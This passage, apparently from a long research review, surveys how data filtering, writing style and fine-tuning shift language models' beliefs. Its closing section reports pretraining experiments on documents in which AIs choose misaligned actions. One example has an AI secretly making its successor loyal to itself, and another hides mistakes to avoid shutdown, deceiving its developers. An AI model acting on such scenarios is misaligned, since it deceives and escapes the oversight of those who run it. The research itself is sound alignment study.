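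Simple hand-written rules also affect some subjects more than others. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a common set of rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens from web pages about science, code and mathematics. The Beam team sorted pages by subject first and developed separate rules for each.

If filters change the mix of topics so much, that change might account for most of their benefit. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Organize the Web*. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing, and worked out the mixture that each of two filters produced. The filters were FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext, a classifier trained to recognise text resembling a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. They then built training sets with the same mixtures but picked pages at random within each combination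 of topic and format. The table shows how models with one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) performed on nine standard tests.

| Training text | Average score | Share of the filter's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 51.6 | None |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2 | All |
| FineWeb-Edu's mixture, random pages | 53.8 | 84% |
| DCLM-fasttext | 55.1 | All |
| DCLM-fasttext's mixture, random pages | 52.8 | 35% |

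Most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit came from its choice of subjects and formats. Science and health made up almost 37% of a sample of its output, according to *CuraWeb* (2026). DCLM-fasttext seems to depend more on which pages it picks within a subject. A scorer for honest reasoning could be tested the same way, by comparing the pages it picks with random pages on the same subjects and in the same formats. If the random pages improved a model's calibration just as much, the scorer would mainly have been choosing subjects and formats.

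FineWeb-Edu also changed the text in ways that hardly affected test scores. Wettig and colleagues measured each model's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts unseen text less well. It was 12.1 without a quality filter, 12.9 with FineWeb-Edu's mixture and 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu itself. The mixture reproduced 84% of the gain in test scores but less than a third of the rise in perplexity. Much of the remaining rise presumably came from which pages FineWeb-Edu picked within each subject. One community's pages could come to dominate a subject through this selection without visibly affecting the test scores.

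Test scores can also mislead because some of a filter's apparent benefit may come from finding pages that contain or resemble the tests. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a family of English and French models, mixed 35 documents taken from standard tests into a large collection of web pages and ranked everything with four filters. The filters known for producing better models generally ranked the test documents higher.

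Quality scores can also depend on document length. Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, as one of their reference sets. Its texts were shorter than the web pages it was compared with, so the classifier learned to give short pages higher scores. Gururangan and colleagues had found the opposite for GPT-3's filter. Adjusting the lengths in the reference set did not remove the bias toward short pages. It disappeared only when the ordinary pages used for training were about as short as the reference texts, because length then no longer distinguished the two groups.

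### Removing the clues from content

Topic is harder to match than length, because careful and careless writers rarely cover exactly the same ground. The Bible is an exception, since many translators have put the same passages into different English. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) took advantage of this in *Style or Content?* They trained a classifier to tell which translation a passage came from, and varied how far the passage's content gave the answer away. They measured this with an overlap parameter,

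$$\alpha = 1-\frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

where $C$ is the passage and $S$ is the style, meaning the translation. $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the style before anyone looks at the text, and $I(C;S)$ is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the passage is known. At $\alpha = 0$, each passage appears in only one translation, so a classifier can succeed by memorising which passages go with which translation. At $\alpha = 1$, every passage appears in all the translations, and content is no help.

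For example, two translations might have ten passages each, with four passages in both and six unique to each. Before seeing a text, there is one bit of uncertainty about which translation it comes from. Knowing the passage identifies the translation 60% of the time and gives no information about it the other 40%, so $I(C;S)$ is 0.6 bits and $\alpha$ is 0.4.

The table gives some of the results for two translations, where guessing would get 50%.

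| Overlap in training | Accuracy at the same overlap | Accuracy when content gave no clue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The classifier trained with no overlap scored 94.9% when tested under the same conditions, but only 55.3%, barely better than guessing, when content no longer revealed which texts were translations. The one trained with full overlap scored between 85% and 89% at every level of overlap. An ordinary test, on new text from the same kind of collection, would have made the worse classifier look better by 8 percentage points. A little overlap in training did not fix this, since the classifier trained at an overlap of 0.2 still lost almost 30 points.

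Suppose a developer trains a scorer for honest reasoning on forum posts and random web pages. Each text exists in only one version, so its content always reveals which group it came from. High accuracy on held-out forum posts would therefore be weak evidence that the scorer had learned to recognise careful reasoning. To learn that, it would need careful and careless versions of the same claims. Wikipedia sentences from before and after editors made them more neutral come close to this for one habit, neutral wording.

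An auditor could test a scorer on the three accounts of Harrowmere's speed limit. The forum post, the forecast and the Wikipedia article give much the same evidence, so they should get similar scores, and each should score well above a version that says injuries will "obviously" fall. If the forum post scored much higher than the other two, the scorer would probably be rewarding signs of membership in the forum's community. The scores should also stay about the same when the topic is a risk from AI instead of the speed limit and the argument is equally good.

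The test is narrow because Liu and colleagues used one type of classifier and one book, the Bible, and a translator's wording differs from an author's honesty about evidence. Their measure also counts only identical passages as shared content, so two essays on AI risk would count as unrelated. But an accuracy figure could also mislead for any other scorer whose training examples differ in both style and subject.

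### Why shares must be checked within topics

A filter can give one community a large share of the text on its favourite subject but a tiny share of the whole corpus. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, 100,000 of them about AI risk, and one community wrote 0.01% of all the documents but 5% of those on AI risk. A filter for honest reasoning passes 60% of the community's documents and 2% of everyone else's, whatever the subject. After filtering, the community accounts for 3,000 of the 4,900 documents on AI risk (61%), but only 6,000 of the roughly 2 million documents overall (0.3%).

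| | All documents | Documents on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Community, before filtering | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Everyone else, before filtering | 99,990,000 | 95,000 |
| Community, after filtering | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Everyone else, after filtering | 1,999,800 | 1,900 |
| Community's share before filtering | 0.01% | 5% |
| Community's share after filtering | 0.3% | 61% |

The community's documents are 30 times as likely to pass the filter as anyone else's, so filtering multiplies the ratio of community documents to others by 30, both in the whole corpus and within the topic. The community grows from one in 20 documents on the topic to a majority, but it remains a tiny minority of the whole corpus, where it starts at one in 10,000.

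The opinions in the selected text shift accordingly. Suppose that 80% of the community's documents on AI risk express belief B, compared with 20% of other people's, and that the filter takes no account of B. Filtering then raises the share of AI risk documents that express B from 23% to 57%. A model trained on the selected text could adopt B because most documents on the topic express it, without any source inference.

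A gap as wide as 60% to 2% may be unrealistic. If outsiders who write about AI risk were more careful than most people and 10% of their documents passed, the community's share of the topic would be 24%. *AboutMe* found that a filter that kept 10% of pages overall kept 43% of the game developers' pages. If 43% of the community's documents and 10% of outsiders' documents passed, the community's share would rise from 5% to about 18%.

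The filter's threshold also affects how much it can raise a community's share of the text. A filter that passes half of everyone else's documents can at most double the ratio of community documents to others, which would put the community at under 10% of the text on AI risk. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filtering is mainly useful for removing bad text, not for finding a small set of excellent text. A lenient filter that only removes bad text would concentrate a community's opinions less, but it would also select less strongly for careful reasoning.

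Sorting pages by topic before filtering, as the Olmo 3 team did, would keep AI risk from taking up a larger share of the corpus, but the community could still have written most of the selected text on AI risk. A random sample of all the selected text would be unlikely to reveal this. In the example, an auditor who drew 1,000 documents would expect about three from the community and two or three on AI risk. If the auditor instead drew 100 of the selected documents on AI risk, about 61 would come from the community. A developer therefore has to check each source's share within the topics where its members have distinctive views.

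## Fine-tuning experiments on beliefs that spread from narrow or styled text

Source inference could shift a model's views on AI even if the added text were only about gardening or speed limits, so checking each source's share within a topic would not detect it. Fine-tuning experiments can test for it, because researchers can train a model on a few hundred answers about one subject and then question it about others.

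No controlled study appears to have fine-tuned a model on rationalist posts or forecasters' rationales and then measured its beliefs on other subjects. In an early related study, *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 4.7 million tweets by Republican supporters and another on as many by Democratic supporters. Each copy completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" a thousand times, and a program rated the completions as positive or negative. The researchers used these ratings to predict which party's supporters would view each of 30 public figures and groups more favorably in a national survey. With the best phrasing, 97% of the predictions were correct.

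A much simpler method, searching the same tweets for each name or surname and rating the matches, did almost as well, giving the right answer for 28 of the 30 (93%). About two-thirds of the completions also appeared in the training tweets. The experiment therefore mostly measured how well a model repeats opinions from its training text, whereas source inference concerns opinions that the text never expresses.

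### Economics answers and other political subjects

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, the study that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on economics, is the most thorough test of spread to other subjects. The researchers obtained a right-leaning, a left-leaning and an even-handed answer to each of 200 questions, such as what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answer on taxes warned that taxing capital discourages investment, while the left-leaning one argued that wealth is concentrated at the top and that governments can tax it effectively. Both used dry academic prose and appealed to empirical research. After checking that no answer strayed from economics, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on each set of answers four times.

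The main measure is a shift score. A judge, also GPT-4.1, places every answer on a scale from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). For a test question $p$, the shift is

$$\Delta(p)=\bar{s}(p,\text{fine-tuned})-\bar{s}(p,\text{original})$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score over several answers from the same model. If the original model's answers about prison sentences average 0.55 and the fine-tuned model's average 0.30, the shift is −0.25, a move to the right. The table gives average shifts for some of the ten subjects that the team tested.

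| Subject | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Moral questions | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Average of all ten subjects | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.05 |

Training on right-leaning economics moved the model to the right on all ten subjects, and training on left-leaning economics moved it to the left. Answers to 46 questions about hobbies and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved. The shifts also appeared in a test that didn't use a judge, in which the model answered 159 two-option questions with a single letter each. The right-trained model chose the left-leaning option 23% of the time, and the left-trained model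 chose it 84% of the time.

The team also compared the models with the American public on 1,506 survey questions, scoring each model by its closeness to Democrats minus its closeness to Republicans. The original model scored +0.05, the right-trained model +0.01 and the left-trained model +0.07. The two fine-tuned models differed most on guns (−0.03 against +0.21 in the 2020 survey) and not at all on automation (+0.01 for both). Perhaps party supporters differ little about automation, so adopting a party's outlook would not change a model's answers. Views on AI might therefore not follow political slant, even if they follow membership of a forum.

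The balanced set moved the model slightly to the right. The team concludes that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. But the model may just have moved to the middle. On new economics questions, the original model averaged 0.54, a little left of centre, and the model trained on balanced answers averaged 0.50. A high-virtue corpus would contain a lot of even-handed prose and might also move any model that starts off-centre toward the middle. An evaluator who saw only the shift could mistake it for an imported opinion.

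Other training sets did not discuss policy. One consisted of 100 short answers about music from someone who prefers country to hip-hop. It moved the model to the right by an average of 0.22 across the ten subjects, about as much as the economics did, with only about 19,000 tokens of training. Practical advice on business and finance, with a slight slant, had about three-quarters of the effect of the academic economics. Fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a consultant concerned with diversity, moved the model to the left by 0.15.

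One of the music sets gives some support to source inference. Training on answers from an imagined classical-music snob moved the model right on personal relationships (−0.19) but left on the environment (+0.08). The team suggests that a snobbish music professor does not have consistently right-wing views. If so, the model's answers followed the opinions of a type of person rather than a single political scale. But the team proposed this explanation after seeing the result and did not test other professors with known opinions.

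At least part of the spread probably comes from associations with the word "right", which don't require the model to infer who wrote the text. The model trained on right-leaning economics became more likely to choose starboard over port (58% of the time, up from 47%) and clockwise over anticlockwise (63%, up from 59%), although conservative economists have no known preference for clockwise motion.

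### Examples in a prompt as a preview

Before training a model on some text, a developer can put a few samples of it in the prompt and see how the model's answers change. This is called few-shot prompting, and its effect ends with the conversation. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* compared it with fine-tuning. The team put five economics answers in the original GPT-4.1's prompt, told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics, and repeated the test with five different selections of answers.

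On new economics questions, putting the examples in the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On the ten other subjects, fine-tuning had moved the model by about 0.2 in each direction, while left-leaning examples in the prompt moved it by 0.15 and right-leaning ones by only 0.01. On criminal justice, right-leaning examples in the prompt moved the model 0.11 to the left, while fine-tuning on the same material moved it 0.31 to the right.

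The team recommends few-shot prompting as a low-compute way to preview the effects of fine-tuning, but notes that fine-tuning can shift opinions on subjects that the prompt leaves unchanged. The economics results suggest that a shift under prompting is a good reason to expect one from training, but that the absence of a shift is weak evidence that training won't cause one. GPT-4.1's earlier training may keep its usual opinions in place when it only reads a few examples, and fine-tuning can weaken that effect.

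Similar averages can also hide large differences. The team applied the method to another group's training set, in which a model claims to be conscious. Across 20 related attitudes, the fine-tuned model expressed each attitude an average of 32% of the time, and the prompted model 27%. But the prompted model expressed a desire for more power in 87% of answers, compared with 51% for the fine-tuned model. The prompted model agreed that self-improving AI systems are good overall 50% of the time, compared with 94% for the fine-tuned model.

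A developer considering training on a forum archive could run the same check in an afternoon by putting five of its careful posts about cooking or city planning in the prompt and then asking the model a set of questions about AI risk. A shift in the answers towards the forum's views would be a warning, but if there were no shift, the developer would still have to train a model on the archive to find out whether it imports those views.

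### Rewriting the answers in another tone

Economics answers contain opinions, so training on them cannot show the effect of style alone. In one of two tests of style, the team rewrote the slanted economics answers in ChatGPT's friendly tone but kept their content and structure. The table compares the original and rewritten answers. The last column shows how often a judge found a model's answers extreme in response to open questions such as "What do you think about immigrants?"

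| Economics training set | Average shift on ten subjects | Left-leaning choices in the two-option test | Extreme answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning, academic prose | −0.20 | 23% | 28% |
| Right-leaning, assistant's tone | −0.13 | 27% | 2% |
| Left-leaning, academic prose | +0.19 | 84% | 1% |
| Left-leaning, assistant's tone | +0.16 | 83% | 0% |

The assistant's tone weakened the spread of beliefs in the judge's ratings, where the gap between the right-trained and left-trained models shrank by more than a quarter, from about 0.40 to 0.29. But when the models had to pick one of two options, the gap shrank only from 61 to 56 percentage points, and on the survey questions it was slightly wider with the assistant's tone. The academic prose seems to have changed how the models worded their opinions more than which opinions they chose.

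Tone made a much bigger difference to how often the model gave extreme answers. After training on right-leaning academic prose, the model gave extreme answers to 28% of the open questions, including claims that differences between racial groups are largely inherited. When the training text used the assistant's tone, the rate was 2%, and the original model gave no extreme answers. The 28% is uncertain because there were only eight open questions (the team's interval runs from 7% to 48%). One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to be careful in its usual assistant's voice, and the model keeps fewer of those habits when it switches to an academic voice, even a measured one.

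The other test came closer to changing style alone. The team wrote 100 answers about food safety as plain science, then had them rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine, with instructions to keep the content the same. The judge rated the model's answers to other questions from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1 (credulous). Training on the wellness version raised the scores on every subject, from a rise of 0.21 for science in general to 0.55 for architecture and design. Scores on health questions rose by 0.49.

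Much of this could be the judge reacting to tone. Scores on the 46 questions about hobbies and practical skills, which had barely changed in the economics experiment, rose by 0.27 after training on the wellness version and fell by 0.27 after training on the plain science. Subjects like jigsaw puzzles leave little room for a model to become more or less credulous. Even the original model scored 0.34 on hobbies, compared with 0.06 on science, presumably because the judge read relaxed, chatty answers as unscientific. The average rise across the twelve other subjects was 0.42. Subtracting 0.27 leaves about 0.15 on average, and nothing for science in general. The subtraction is crude, since tone may affect the scores of some subjects more than others.

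The team also tested whether the models would agree with dangerous delusions or plans. They wrote 40 prompts in which users describe these, such as a plan to skip insulin in the belief that blocked chakras cause diabetes. A judge scored each reply from 0 (agrees completely) to 1 (pushes back completely). The original model averaged 0.74, and the one trained on the wellness version averaged 0.58. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model firmly corrected the idea, while the fine-tuned one sympathised and called the user's wish to take decisive action understandable. This is a change in substance, because the fine-tuned model left the false belief uncorrected, though a gentler tone may also have lowered some scores.

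It is less clear that the wellness tone caused the drop. The business and finance advice has no wellness tone, yet training on the right-leaning version lowered pushback further, to 0.51, and training on the even-handed version lowered it to 0.67. The fairest comparison is with the plain-science version of the same food questions, which scored 0.82. But both slanted sets of academic economics also scored 0.82, so that score does not indicate a special benefit from scientific prose.

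The rewriting changed epistemic style as well as tone, leaving less evidence and more personal testimony. In the team's example, the plain answer names bacteria, gives temperature limits and explains the effects of acidity and moisture. The wellness answer keeps the temperature limits but drops the names of the bacteria and most of the chemistry, and adds the writer's own habits, such as always using a thermometer. The change in epistemic style makes the experiment more relevant to a high-virtue corpus, but the experiment can't show whether that change or the change in tone mattered.

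If prose that handles evidence loosely makes a model less willing to correct people, careful prose might make it more willing, which is what a developer would want. Neither test measured whether careful prose also leads a model to adopt the other opinions of people who write carefully.

The team repeated much of the work on Gemma-3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, and found smaller effects. The judge's scores shifted by −0.04 after training on right-leaning economics and by +0.09 after training on left-leaning economics. Balanced economics moved Gemma further right (−0.06) than the right-leaning set did, and plain food-safety answers moved it almost as far (−0.03). The original Gemma averaged 0.58, so these sets may again have pulled it towards the neutral middle of the scale. Results on the two-option test followed the slant of the training sets more closely. The original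 model chose the left-leaning option 39% of the time, compared with 21% after training on the right-leaning set, 32% after the balanced one and 46% after the left-leaning one.

The team reported only political shifts for the Gemma food-safety models, so the finding that a wellness tone makes a model more credulous comes from GPT-4.1 alone.

### Beliefs implied by everyday reactions

Text can also imply a belief without stating it. A forum member who expects AI to be dangerous may show it only in how they react to a product launch. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested whether models learn beliefs from such reactions. They chose six beliefs that people hold about themselves, from the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. For each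 belief, GPT-4o wrote about 340 short first-person reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of them.

The researchers trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time. They gave each model a questionnaire in which every item describes a situation and offers six replies, one per belief. They counted the reply to which the model gave the highest probability as its choice. The main result covers 60 items about matters that the training reactions did not address, such as what the person remembers, how they cope and why they think something happened. The trained belief's share of the choices rose from 16.7%, the rate expected from guessing, to between 31% and 41%.

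As a control, Wu and colleagues trained three models on emotionally neutral replies to the same events. The neutral replies alone raised the share of choices expressing the belief of being worthy by 14 to 24 percentage points. Compared only with the untrained model, that rise would have looked like an implanted belief. Training on reactions written from the belief of being worthy raised the share by a further 5 to 17 points. For every belief, the models trained on it chose it more often than the models trained on neutral replies did. A study of careful prose would therefore need equally careful text by people outside the community as a control.

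The effect also depended on who seemed to be speaking. The researchers presented the same sentences in four ways and found the following shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

| Presentation of the reactions | Shift towards the belief (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 |
| Another person's thoughts | 16.5 |
| Entries in the model's own thought diary | 13.8 |
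| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 |

Two other models showed the same order. Forum posts in a pretraining corpus are other people's writing, so they resemble the second row more than the first. On this evidence, a belief would still spread from forum posts, but less than from an assistant's own replies.

Some of the trained models also behaved differently on tasks unrelated to the questionnaire. Models trained on the belief that they are incapable could answer about as many factual questions as models trained on the belief that they are capable. But when "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" models chose it about three to six times as often on questions that both groups could answer correctly. An evaluator who counted only admissions of ignorance might mistake this for intellectual humility.

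It is unclear how far the model had formed a belief. When the researchers subtracted each reply's score under a neutral prompt, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell to about 6 points and no longer favoured the trained belief over the others. The model had largely learned to prefer certain kinds of sentence whatever the situation, though this is a weaker explanation for the change in "I don't know" answers. The beliefs were also about the speaker, and a model's existing views about the world may be harder to shift because so much of its earlier training text was about the world.

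### Survey opinions, sports teams and old bird names

Training on real people's opinions about one subject might also shift answers about another. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on US opinion survey questions to match the spread of public opinion. If 54% of people called more spending on education a top priority, the model was meant to give that answer a probability of 54%. Jo trained the model on one of eight topics at a time and tested it on the others. Its answers moved closer to the public's in all but one pairing of training and test topics. Some of the largest gains came when the model was trained on politics and tested on trust in institutions, or trained on technology, including AI, and tested on the culture around technology.

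A model's answers can move closer to the public's without the public's outlook having spread to the model. The measure, Wasserstein distance, reflects how much probability would have to move between options, and how far, to turn the model's answers into the public's. On the education question, 54% of people chose "a top priority", 34% "important", 8% "a lower priority" and 4% "should not be done". A model that was certain of "a lower priority" would be 1.46 steps away from the public on average, while one that had learned nothing about anyone's opinions and gave all four options equal odds would be only 0.88 steps away.

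Training may have flattened the model's answers in this way. When Jo made the original model less certain in all its answers, without training it on opinions, the average distance for the whole dataset fell from 0.22 to 0.17. Training brought it down to 0.13 on new questions. The trained model also became less certain and less accurate on most of the general-knowledge topics that Jo plotted, which fits this explanation. To show that opinions spread, Jo would need to train the model on one group's answers and check whether it moved towards that group and away from others.

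Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on opposing sports preferences. He trained one to name teams from the American South as its favourites and the other to name teams from coastal states. Each training set had just under 100 examples, which repeated one question with different answers. Terry predicted that the Southern model would become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. He then asked both to rate their support for nine political positions from 0 to 9.

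Both models moved far from the original, but in much the same direction. Both became more favourable to gun rights, usually a conservative position, and to abortion, usually a liberal one. Both often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, whereas the original model had rated it 5. When Terry asked them to explain their more surprising ratings, some replies contradicted the rating and others were gibberish.

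Terry offers two simple explanations. The original model normally denies having opinions, so training it to name a favourite team may have taught it to express opinions of any kind. Or the training may have damaged the model and made its answers noisier. The two sets of teams may also have been too similar, since many Southern states have a coast. A third copy, trained on teams from all over the country, would have shown how much of the change was unrelated to region. Without it, the experiment mainly shows that a change in political answers can easily be mistaken for an imported ideology.

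The country-music experiment may have had a different result because its answers gave reasons, such as a wish for songs without filthy lyrics, whereas a bare list of teams reveals little about the person who likes them. But the two experiments also used different models and training settings, which could explain the difference instead.

Terry cites work by Betley and colleagues (2025) on what they called weird generalization, in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds came to act as though it were from the nineteenth century in general. A bird's name doesn't imply a view on any other subject, so the most likely link is the period when people used that name. A community's vocabulary could give a model a similar clue, but it may be a weaker one, because words such as "updated" and "Bayesian" now appear in many kinds of writing, while obsolete names point clearly to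 one period.

### Whether models trust careful prose more

Careful style could also affect whether a model takes up claims that the text does state. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model takes up a claim more readily when it looks like earlier claims that proved reliable. They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and wrote definitions that gave famous people made-up aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each definition carried one of two tags, both random strings of letters.

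In the first stage of training, the model saw definitions of aliases along with questions and answers about them. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, while those with the other tag never did. For example, if a reliably tagged definition said "xyz" meant Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, some with one tag and some with the other. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The model had learned to absorb more from new text with that tag, as well as which old definitions to believe.

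The effect was small. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters, grew with model size, and weakened when the tags predicted reliability less consistently. When the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag, and this result remains unexplained.

Careful prose might work like the reliable tag. If claims with sources and hedges agreed with the rest of the pretraining text more often than other claims did, a model could learn to absorb more from documents written that way. A community's stated views on AI risk would then influence the model more in a careful post than in a rant. This effect would not require the model to work out who wrote the post, and would not carry over beliefs the post never mentions. The experiment used tags that were easy to recognise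 and always reliable, and no one has shown the same effect for a style of writing.

A shift in beliefs that the added text never mentions is better evidence of source inference than a finding that careful dissent changes a model more than careless dissent does. Models may absorb more from prose that looks reliable, so careful dissent could have a larger effect even without source inference.

### From small fine-tunes to pretraining

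Fine-tuning experiments are a good way to reveal links that a model already has. Two hundred economics answers contain no information about which views on prisons tend to go with low taxes, so GPT-4.1 must have learned the connection earlier, most likely in pretraining. Fine-tuning a model on careful prose could likewise test whether it already links that style with certain views on AI risk, but it could not show how much stronger the link would become if a developer gave careful text more weight in pretraining.

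The proportion of narrow text also differs. In these experiments the narrow text was usually all that the model trained on, and every answer in a set took the same side. The hypothetical forum archive would make up only about 2% of a midtraining mixture even after seven passes, and the rest would include text by plenty of people who disagree. Competing views seem to weaken the effect. When Wu and colleagues replaced some of the reactions in a training set, the intended belief became less distinct, and replacements that expressed a different belief had a larger effect than neutral ones. In the economics experiment, adding an equal amount of generic text halved the leftward shift and almost removed the rightward one.

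In absolute terms, though, pretraining would involve far more text. The country-music set changed GPT-4.1's answers with about 19,000 tokens of training, and a forum archive is thousands of times larger. The archive would also state the community's beliefs outright. Nobody can confidently infer from the fine-tuning results whether pretraining would have a larger or smaller effect, because the community's text would be a smaller share of the training data but a larger total quantity.

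Timing also matters. The researchers trained finished assistants and tested them straight afterwards. Text added in pretraining or midtraining would instead affect a model that has no settled character yet. Post-training would follow, and it might remove the imported views or select an assistant character that already had them.

The missing experiment would take little compute, since the Gemma replication in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* ran 16 fine-tunes in about 1.3 hours on a single high-end processor. A researcher could write 200 answers about gardening in three versions with the same facts: one in the forum's style, one equally careful but in plain words, and one with no hedges or sources. After training a separate copy of a model on each version, the researcher would ask all three about AI risk and other subjects on which the forum has distinctive views, using fixed answer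 options so that tone could not sway a judge. Any difference between the plain careful version and the unhedged one would come from careful reasoning, and any further shift with the forum's style would come from the community's conventions. Since Gemma's shifts were smaller than GPT-4.1's, the researcher should include a large model before concluding that style carries no beliefs.

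## Pretraining experiments with writing about AI risk

A few teams have added writing about AI systems during pretraining or midtraining, the stages where a developer would use text chosen for careful reasoning. They varied how the AI systems in the text behaved, but not how careful its reasoning was. Their results therefore help show whether a model absorbs the content of its training text, but are much less informative about whether it picks up beliefs from the text's style.

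### Stating a view and acting it out

A model trained on a lot of forum text about AI risk could change in two ways. It might start to state the community's view, for example by putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% instead of 2%. Or it might start to act the way the community says AIs will act, for example by hiding a mistake so that its developers don't shut it down.

Source inference predicts only the first change, because that change concerns the person who wrote the text. A forum member who warns that AIs will deceive people doesn't want them to, so a model that adopted this person's outlook would call AI dangerous and, if anything, try to be honest. The second change concerns a character in the text. A model whose prompt includes "You are an AI" may predict its own next action from what AIs do in its training documents. Such a model could deceive its developers while telling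 people that AI is safe.

*Could we make LLMs more likely to be benevolent*, a forum post, conjectures that alarming writing about AI spreads further online than reassuring writing, so models will state too low a chance that AI turns out to be benevolent. Evidence on models' stated estimates comes mainly from questioning finished models, while the controlled experiments measured behaviour.

### Training on examples of good and bad AI behaviour

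Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether text about misaligned AIs (those that act against their developers' intentions) makes a model misaligned too. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web pages and then on a 50-billion-token midtraining mixture, and varied only the writing about AI.

They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each of which describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the questions from published texts on AI safety. For the 2,671 questions based on blogs, essays and podcasts, the team had other models write thousands of invented news articles, research papers, film plots and other documents in which an AI in a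 similar situation chose either the aligned or the misaligned action. The other 1,503 questions, the held-out ones, came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

The baseline model trained on ordinary text. The team trained a second model on text from which a blocklist had removed most writing about AI. The list flagged any document with a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "MIRI" (an AI safety organisation), and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". The team replaced the flagged documents, which made up 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, with random unflagged ones. Other models trained on unfiltered text plus either misalignment or alignment documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages.

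In further runs, the team added the documents only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage at the end, where they made up half of the stage's one billion tokens. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when the prompt described it as an AI.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Held-out questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
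| Ordinary text (baseline) | 45% | 40% | 39% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 26% |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 19% |
| Misalignment documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 41% |
| Misalignment documents at the end only | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Alignment documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 10% |
| Alignment documents in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 20% |
| Alignment documents at the end only | 1% | 1% | 14% |

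Before post-training, misalignment documents spread throughout training had a small effect on the questions they matched and none on the held-out ones. When the same kind of document came late in training, misaligned choices on held-out questions rose from 40% to 60% or more, even though the late runs used only about 500 million tokens of these documents, less than a tenth as many as the runs that included them throughout. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. If timing matters as much for forum text, that text would have the most influence in midtraining, which is where a developer would probably put a small archive of careful writing.

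The effect of alignment documents carried over to the held-out questions whenever the team added them. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and then rejects it. Training on a lot of text about how AIs might go wrong can therefore make a model less likely to choose misaligned actions. The AI's final choice in the text seems to matter more than how much the text discusses danger.

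Post-training consisted of about two million example conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse replies. It barely changed the baseline's rate on held-out questions, perhaps because its safety examples were mostly about harmful requests from users, not AIs that seek power. But it removed most of the effect of the late misalignment documents. With the prompt used in the table, the gap between the models trained on those documents and the baseline shrank from at least 20 percentage points to between 2 and 4. When the prompt didn't say that the model was an AI, the remaining gap was 9 or 10 points. The benefit of the alignment documents lasted better. The model trained on them throughout was 34 points below the baseline before post-training and 29 points below it afterward.

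The model whose training included misalignment documents throughout ended up at 19%, about half the baseline's rate. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. If so, giving more weight to grim writing about AI could eventually make a model behave better. But the result may be a fluke. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the team couldn't afford to repeat runs with different random starting points, so nobody knows how much the rates would vary by chance.

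These questions are also a narrow test. The team tried two other sets of alignment text, both long fiction. One consisted of classic stories, including *Huckleberry Finn*, with a kind and steadfast AI added. Both sets reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents written to match the questions. Tice and colleagues say the matched documents may have worked so well mainly because they resembled the test. Those documents also had little effect on broad personality traits such as openness and extraversion. Forum posts about AI timelines or the ethics of AI research are less like the test questions than the matched documents were, and often less like them than the fiction was.

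### The same documents in a larger model

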